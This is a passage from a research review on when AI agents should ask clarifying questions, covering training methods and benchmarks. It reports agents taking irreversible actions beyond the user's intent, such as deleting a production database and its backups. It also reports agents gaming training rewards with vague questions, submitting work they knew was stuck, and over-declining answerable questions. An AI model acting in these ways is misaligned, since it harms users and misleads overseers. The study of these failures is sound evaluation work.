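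Li and colleagues compare that 0.774 with 0.726 for the steerable model from Berant and colleagues, which uses the same underlying model. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ and the steerable model's results include conversations with α = 20, where it was supposed to ask rarely.

### How this credit differs from the value of information

The credit in CIGAsk is closer to information gain. Take the two sets of backups, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a truthful answer. If the user means the older set, the reply raises its probability from 0.7 to 1, for a credit of 0.36. If the user means the nightly copies, the credit is 1.20. On average, the question earns

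0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61

With logarithms to base 2, this would be the 0.88 bits calculated earlier, and it likewise doesn't depend on whether the deletion is permanent.

CIGAsk avoids one weakness of information gain about the user's situation. Asking why the user wants the files gone would get no credit, because the reply wouldn't change the probability of the correct set. But a question can get credit even if the reply doesn't change the action. Suppose a question about a reversible deletion would move the probability that the older set is the correct one to either 0.9 or 0.6. The question would get some credit on average, though the agent should delete the older set in both cases.

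BACE starts with an estimate closer to the value of information. Before reinforcement learning, Khebour and Krishnaswamy take points from 150 training tasks and continue from each in two ways, once answering immediately and once asking one question first. The difference in reward estimates the question's value minus the penalty for asking. Later training also accounts for further questions. A developer could use the same comparison for a deletion agent by rewarding it with the payoff of the action it takes.

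### Training compared with calculation at run time

| | Training in advance | Calculating at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A large amount once, then little per decision | Many model calls at every turn |
| A new question cost | Retraining, or a model that takes costs as inputs | Changing one number |
| The simulated user | Shapes the model's habits | Predicts replies to each question |
| Main data needed | Many tasks with known right answers | Estimates of intents, replies and payoffs |

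CIGAsk's reinforcement learning took about 22 hours on eight H100 AI chips. That may be worthwhile for an assistant that has millions of similar conversations, but not for one that handles a few unusual tasks. Training also doesn't guarantee a better policy. REVOIR did better than a fine-tuned model in the kitchen test.

Wrong assumptions about the user are a problem for both methods, but they are easier to correct at run time. If real users are less reliable than expected, the designer can lower the assumed accuracy of their answers. A trained model may need retraining. Suppose it learned with a user who was always right, and its best guess about the permanent deletion has a probability of 0.7. If real users are right only 80% of the time, the question is worth (0.8 − 0.7) × 30 = 3 instead of 9, but the model would not have learned to make that adjustment.

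### How training goes wrong

Rewarding an agent for the information it obtains can teach it to ask vague questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their cooperative simulated user treated questions such as "Is there anything else to add?" as a cue to reveal the next part of the request. The agent soon asked such questions repeatedly and earned high rewards in training, but it did badly on tasks that required precise questions. The researchers then switched to a stricter simulated user for training and kept the cooperative one for testing.

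A growing share of generic questions is a warning sign when the reward rises but success on new tasks does not. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by comparing the information reward for questions about a specific missing fact with the reward for generic ones, after matching the length of the users' replies. Without the matching, a generic question could look informative just because it drew a long reply.

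Rewarding a model just for asking may achieve nothing. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers hid parts of a simulated user's replies and gave the agent a bonus of 0.1 for moves such as asking for the missing information. The bonus changed neither its behaviour nor its results. Prompting the agent to ask made it do so five times as often after a gap, but it didn't complete more tasks. In replayed conversations, asking whenever something was missing recovered 12% of the gain from full replies, while a single request at the right point recovered 41%.

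Models can also learn to ask too few questions. In one of the five GRPO runs by Khebour and Krishnaswamy, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training tasks. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the tasks that needed more. Its average reward was still 0.881, compared with 0.938 for imitation, because most tasks needed one question or none. A developer who watched only the average could easily miss the change, so it helps to track results separately by the number of questions a task needs. The opposite problem, too much caution, appears when the reward doesn't penalise declining answerable questions. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained without that penalty declined far more answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell sharply.

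Assistants sometimes ask for facts the user has already given. One participant in the study by Wu and colleagues complained that even the trained assistant did this. For requests to fix software, *Asking What Matters* (2026) proposes a reward that falls as the share of questions already answered in the request rises. The reward also penalises repetitive questions and those the user probably couldn't answer. Each measure is a share of the questions asked, so ten good questions score as well as one. The training would still need a separate penalty for the number of questions.

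Another risk is that the model learns the habits of one simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little with an agent trained with a more varied one. The first agent earned higher rewards in training but did worse with users simulated by other models. A high training reward followed by a sharp drop when another model plays the user is a sign of this kind of overfitting. A simulated user may also be more cooperative than real users, answering every question accurately and never leaving. Testing with users who ignore questions, answer vaguely or lose patience would show how much the agent depends on that cooperation.

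Training also suffers when the simulated user answers questions incorrectly. When Li and colleagues used a 3B model instead of GPT-4o as the simulated user, CIGAsk's score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and it asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. The 3B model's reply matched its assigned intent in only one of the eight conversations checked. Wrong replies earn good questions little credit or even a penalty, so the training did less to encourage asking. A 7B simulated user replied correctly in all eight conversations, and the assistant trained with it scored 0.783.

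## Testing whether agents ask when they should

Some agents calculate the value of a question before each turn, and others learn in training when to ask. An evaluator can test both by changing the situation and checking whether the agent changes its decision.

### Five predictions

When a request has two readings, asking the user which one they meant is worth (r − p)D, where r is the chance that the user's answer is right, p is the chance that the agent's best guess is right, and D is the loss from a mistake or, if the user can correct it, the effort of correcting it. An agent should therefore ask more often as requests become more ambiguous, mistakes more harmful and answers more reliable, and less often as questions become more of a burden and mistakes easier to correct.

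The first row below is a made-up case in which asking is only slightly better than acting. Each later row changes one factor, which is enough to reverse the decision.

| | Best guess is right | Answer is right | Loss from a mistake | Question cost | Value of the question | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 100% | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | Ask |
| Clearer request | 90% | 100% | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | Act |
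| Less harmful mistake | 80% | 100% | 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | Act |
| Less reliable user | 80% | 90% | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | Act |
| Busier user | 80% | 100% | 10 | 3 | 2 | Act |
| Mistake the user can correct | 80% | 100% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Act |

An evaluator can build a test in the same way by writing several versions of a request for each of many tasks. The versions differ in one factor, while the files, tools and right action stay the same. To estimate p, the evaluator can run the agent with no means of asking and measure how often it guesses correctly. The starting case should be close to the point where asking and acting are equally good, because further away even a large change shouldn't alter the decision.

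Some of the requests should be completely clear. An agent shouldn't ask about these even when the stakes are high, because there is nothing to find out. It also helps to ask the agent after each run how harmful a mistake would have been, because an agent that overlooked the danger needs a different remedy from one that saw it and acted anyway.

### Why the rate of asking is a poor score

Suppose half of the deletions on the company's server are permanent and half are reversible, with the same payoffs as before. Two agents each ask half the time. The one that asks only about permanent deletions gains an average of 3.75 per task over never asking, while the one that asks only about reversible deletions loses 0.15. A third agent asks every time and gains 3.6, almost as much as the first, because failing to ask about a permanent deletion loses far more than asking needlessly about a reversible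 one.

Counting successful tasks doesn't show whether an agent asked when it should have, because lucky guesses count as successes too. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives agents images from the user's point of view and has them select items on websites. It reports a review of 78 successful runs on tasks designed to test clarification. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while the request could still be read in at least two ways that called for different choices. The agent had received a reply that settled the matter in only three of the 78 runs.

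Several newer tests measure *recall*, the share of missing details that the agent asks about, and *precision*, the share of its questions that concern a missing detail. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) combines them in an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five missing details has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its F1 score is 14.5%.

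The F1 score penalises needless questions but treats every missing detail as equally important. An agent could earn the same score by asking about the reversible deletions as by asking about the permanent ones. If the evaluator knows the payoffs, the average payoff minus a penalty for each question is a better score.

### Ambiguity and possible damage

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying one factor at a time. Its test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. In one cited incident, which resembles the backup example, an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted a company's production database and its backups.

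Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target and two levels of possible damage. At the lower level of damage, the operation affects something contained, while at the higher level a mistake would spread to other people's work and be impossible to undo. Only the wording changes between versions. Code checks what the agent did to the system.

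The researchers tested three models in three *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and run it in a loop. The five combinations used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4, and all could act without the user's confirmation. These are the combined results at the two ends of each scale:

| | Runs in which the agent acted | Actions that were right and went no further than necessary |
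|---|---|---|
| Action clear → vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Target clear → vague | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Damage contained → widespread | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

The agents acted somewhat less often when the target was vague, but the drop was far too small to make up for their worse guesses. Cues about damage made almost no difference. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the combination. This was 27% to 46% of all runs, although Ji and colleagues' abstract gives the higher range as the share of all runs.

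Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked most often, in 44.5% of runs. Its rate rose from 42.0% to 47.1% when the instruction implied more damage. Ji and colleagues call this flat, but it is a small change in the right direction. As the action became vaguer, the rate rose from 30% to 34% and then 63%, before falling to 50%. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily ask which of several files the user means, but that a very vague instruction gives it nothing specific to ask about.

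The test of stakes is weaker than the other two. It has only two levels, and the higher one makes a mistake both more widespread and harder to undo, so the test can't separate the second prediction from the fifth. A quarter of the instructions also name a unique target, which gives the agent less reason to ask, however much damage is possible. This would weaken any measured effect of stakes but probably wouldn't hide a large one. The agents also most often went beyond what was necessary in tasks on shared live systems, such as ones that control traffic or computing capacity, where mistakes spread furthest.

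The harness also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues think an explicit tool for asking the user may explain the difference. A model's result in one harness may not apply in another.

### Gaps that agents don't notice

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the harness more systematically. It ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, with three attempts at each of seven versions of every task, for 20,160 runs in total. In six of the versions, the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing.

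| | Task completed | Rules followed | Both | Estimated gain from the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | +6.6 points |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | +24.1 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | +6.6 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | +9.6 |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | +3.1 |
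| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | +3.2 |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. Huang and colleagues estimated the gains in the last column by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the same task with full instructions. This assumes that one reply supplies everything the agent was missing, so the true gains are probably smaller.

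Missing rules did the most harm, yet the agents rarely asked about them. An agent can't get far without a goal, but it can finish a task while breaking a rule it doesn't know about. The agent may see no ambiguity, so it would calculate that asking has no value. Some of these failures are hard to blame on poor judgement, because asking about every possible rule would greatly burden the user.

The rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because of one harness, NullClaw. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs there and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Results also varied when the same request was repeated. With incomplete instructions, the smaller DeepSeek model succeeded in at least one of three attempts for 39.9% of requests, but in all three for only 11.0%. An evaluator who runs each request once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

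In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues made sure that the gaps mattered. They removed or confused three to five facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and kept only tasks that agents almost never completed without asking. A language model gave the missing fact if the agent's question was about it, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The table shows the database results, where success means passing at least one of three attempts:

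| | Success with all the facts | Success when the agent had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, success fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. These drops make the agents look worse at noticing gaps than they are, because a task fails if one gap remains. An agent that notices each of four gaps 60% of the time notices all four in 13% of attempts. Recall is the fairer measure, but it was still low.

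Many of the gaps became visible only after work began. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A test that gives the agent one chance to ask at the start would therefore fail to measure much of its ability to recognize when it should ask.

An agent that notices a gap doesn't always ask about it either. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classified as alignment problems, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. They also trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant one. Under this reward, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, whatever the stakes. Training improved both recall and precision, with smaller gains on the kind of task the model hadn't trained on.

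*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) tests eleven models on DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese questions that take several web searches to answer. Some steps are ambiguous, and asking the user a question at a clear step counts as a false alarm. On the ambiguous steps, the agents succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed at once, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. The agents chose when to ask, so some of this difference may be due to which steps they found hard. But more searching was unlikely to help much, because only the user would supply the deciding clue.

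A warning about possible ambiguity raised the average F1 score for spotting it from 45% to 65% across the ten models with usable results. The share of correct final answers rose much less, from 29% to 34%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%, even though the model spotted far more of the ambiguities.

Older coding agents did better when every request was ambiguous. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven agents with a scripted user on 2,250 incomplete requests made from 750 programming problems. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing technical details, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. The speed measure penalises long conversations but not long messages, so an agent could score well by asking ten questions at once. Because there were no clear requests, the test also couldn't detect an agent that always asks.

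### Asking the user or looking it up

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The records show that the first payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice, but the user hasn't realised this. In the formula, r is low, so the agent should look in the records instead of asking.

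Liu and colleagues use the term *outcome alignment* for the ability to work out a task's real requirements from both the instruction and the surroundings. They built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The user's first instruction covers at most two of the five, and the agent can discover the rest from the project's code, records or behaviour.

With complete instructions, eight leading models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks. With partial instructions, they did so in only 3% to 28% of tasks on their first submission. Feedback about visible problems helped, but after four submissions the range was still 23% to 63%. In 72 of 100 failures the researchers examined, the main problem was how the agent handled the available evidence. For example, an agent fixed the one double charge the user reported but not the rule that caused it.

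An agent also has to recognise when the records don't contain the answer. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project, and the rest had to come from the user.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tests both skills together. Its agents operate a simulated iPhone for a user with a history of 3,051 activities. If the user wants a table at "my usual restaurant", the agent can find the restaurant in the history, but it has to ask about the time and the number of guests. Asking about the restaurant counts as needless and lowers precision.

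By default, the agents decided for themselves when to ask. For two of the models, the researchers added a phase before the task for the agent to look for gaps and ask about them.

| | Tasks fully correct | Recall | Precision | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
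| Claude Sonnet 5 with the extra phase | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with the extra phase | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

Ning and colleagues see the fall in precision as a sign of too many questions. With the extra phase, Claude Sonnet 5 sent 1.13 more messages per task and got 14.6 more tasks right out of every hundred. If a wrong result is worth nothing, the phase is worthwhile as long as the burden of each extra message on the user is less than about 13% of the value of a correct result. For Qwen3.8-27B, the limit is about 15%. A user would probably accept the extra messages for a flight booking, but perhaps not for a playlist.

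The agents asked 2.3 times as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable. They responded more readily to an obvious obstacle than to a missing detail. One agent booking a trip left the app's default dates in place without treating them as a choice. In its reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered whether to ask, then gave reasons to guess instead.

### What happens when questions become more expensive

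Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, varied the question cost directly. They removed details from tasks in the same three collections that Gulati and colleagues used to study the timing of answers. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user. These are the results of 300 runs with each description:

| | Questions | Gain in average progress on the task |
|---|---|---|
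| A supervisor who is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| A user who is busy but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| An executive who should not be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent asked less often when the user was busier, as the theory predicts. But the user descriptions also included instructions to avoid guessing with the supervisor and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details with the executive. The agent may have simply followed these instructions without considering how busy the user was. A cleaner test would describe only the user's situation.

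Additional questions also seem to bring smaller gains. With the executive, 124 questions added 16.7 points, or 0.13 each. The supervisor answered 142 more questions, which added another 8.9 points, or 0.06 each. An evaluator deciding whether an agent should ask more needs the 0.06 figure, because an average over all questions overstates what the next one would add.

Pu and colleagues rank models by their average gain per question, which favours agents that rarely ask. On one set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points, while GPT-5.2 asked in 87% and gained 6.5. Gemini's gain per question was six times as large, but a user who didn't much mind answering questions would be better off with GPT-5.2's larger total gain. A second set of tasks gives clearer evidence that GPT-5.2 asks too much, because it asked more than twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5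 for the same 32-point gain.

Forcing an agent to ask questions helps only if the agent has something to find out. In *DSABench* (2026), the databases an agent needs depend on what the user meant. On 105 such tasks, letting agents ask one question raised the share of tasks where they found exactly the right databases from about 19% to 60%. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studies agents that write database queries and finds that they stop asking too early and do better when the researchers make them continue.

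Few tests yet cover the newest models. One that does, *PersonaCUABench* (2026), required OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question in each of 370 computer tasks. Without this requirement, the model had asked in 21% to 53% of them, depending on the type of task. The requirement added between 6 and 13 steps on average. Task completion rose by about one percentage point in two groups of tasks and fell by 3 and 11 points in the other two, but none of these changes was clearly different from zero.

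### Claude Code in ordinary use

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studies how people use Anthropic's agents, including 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asks more than twice as often as users interrupt it.

Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons why Claude Code stopped:

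| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Claude Code may have needed to ask a question in some of these cases, but in others the user may have been correcting a mistake that no reasonable question would have prevented.

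The increase with complexity fits the first prediction, since instructions for complex tasks probably leave more unsaid. Complex tasks also take longer and may involve higher stakes, so the data can't show whether the agent is responding to missing information, length or stakes. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

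A more basic limitation is that each usage record shows what happened either with the user's answer or without it, and judging a question requires comparing the two. If a user picks the approach Claude Code would have chosen anyway, the question may have added nothing, but the record doesn't show what Claude Code would have chosen. When the agent doesn't ask, the record doesn't include what the user would have said.

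A company could fill this gap with an experiment on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. Each time the agent was about to ask a question, the software would randomly either send it or have the agent use its best guess. Comparing the results, including the time users spent on answers and corrections, would show how much asking helped. This experiment wouldn't be safe with irreversible actions, which are also rare in ordinary use. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions in a separate sample as irreversible.

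Agents fail to stop in real use as well as in artificial tests. Ji and colleagues list several incidents in which agents, including Replit, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Cursor, took irreversible actions on live systems that went beyond what the user intended. They consider underspecified instructions one of the main causes. We can't tell from these incidents how often an agent stops when it should.

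### More realistic users and tasks

The simulated users in these tests are unusually helpful. Ning and colleagues found that 96.6% of their simulator's replies were accurate and answered exactly what the agent had asked. Real users misread questions, answer only half of them or leave. None of the main tests compares reliable users with unreliable ones, so the third prediction remains largely untested. An evaluator could test it by having the simulated user answer wrongly at a known rate and showing the agent that user's track record.

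Removing details from complete instructions also creates unusual requests. People tend to leave out what they think is obvious, so an agent may be able to infer something from a real omission that it couldn't from a random deletion. Li, Wu and Chang had two experts rate 50 of their requests against real ones from a programming website, and the experts found the two sets about equally natural. This suggests that the wording is realistic, but it doesn't show that real users would leave out the same details.

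In Trinh and colleagues' tasks, a guess almost never works, so a question is worth asking unless it is extremely burdensome. These tasks are good for testing whether an agent notices missing information, but not whether it can decide that the information isn't worth asking about. To test that, an evaluator needs tasks in which the agent's guess is right perhaps 80% or 90% of the time.

None of these studies measures how much the questions burden real people, which Pu and colleagues acknowledge and leave to future work. Researchers could ask participants how much they would pay to avoid a question, as Microsoft's studies of interruptions did with users. Until then, evaluators can report the number of questions and the value gained from the task separately, so that designers can decide how much weight to give each question.
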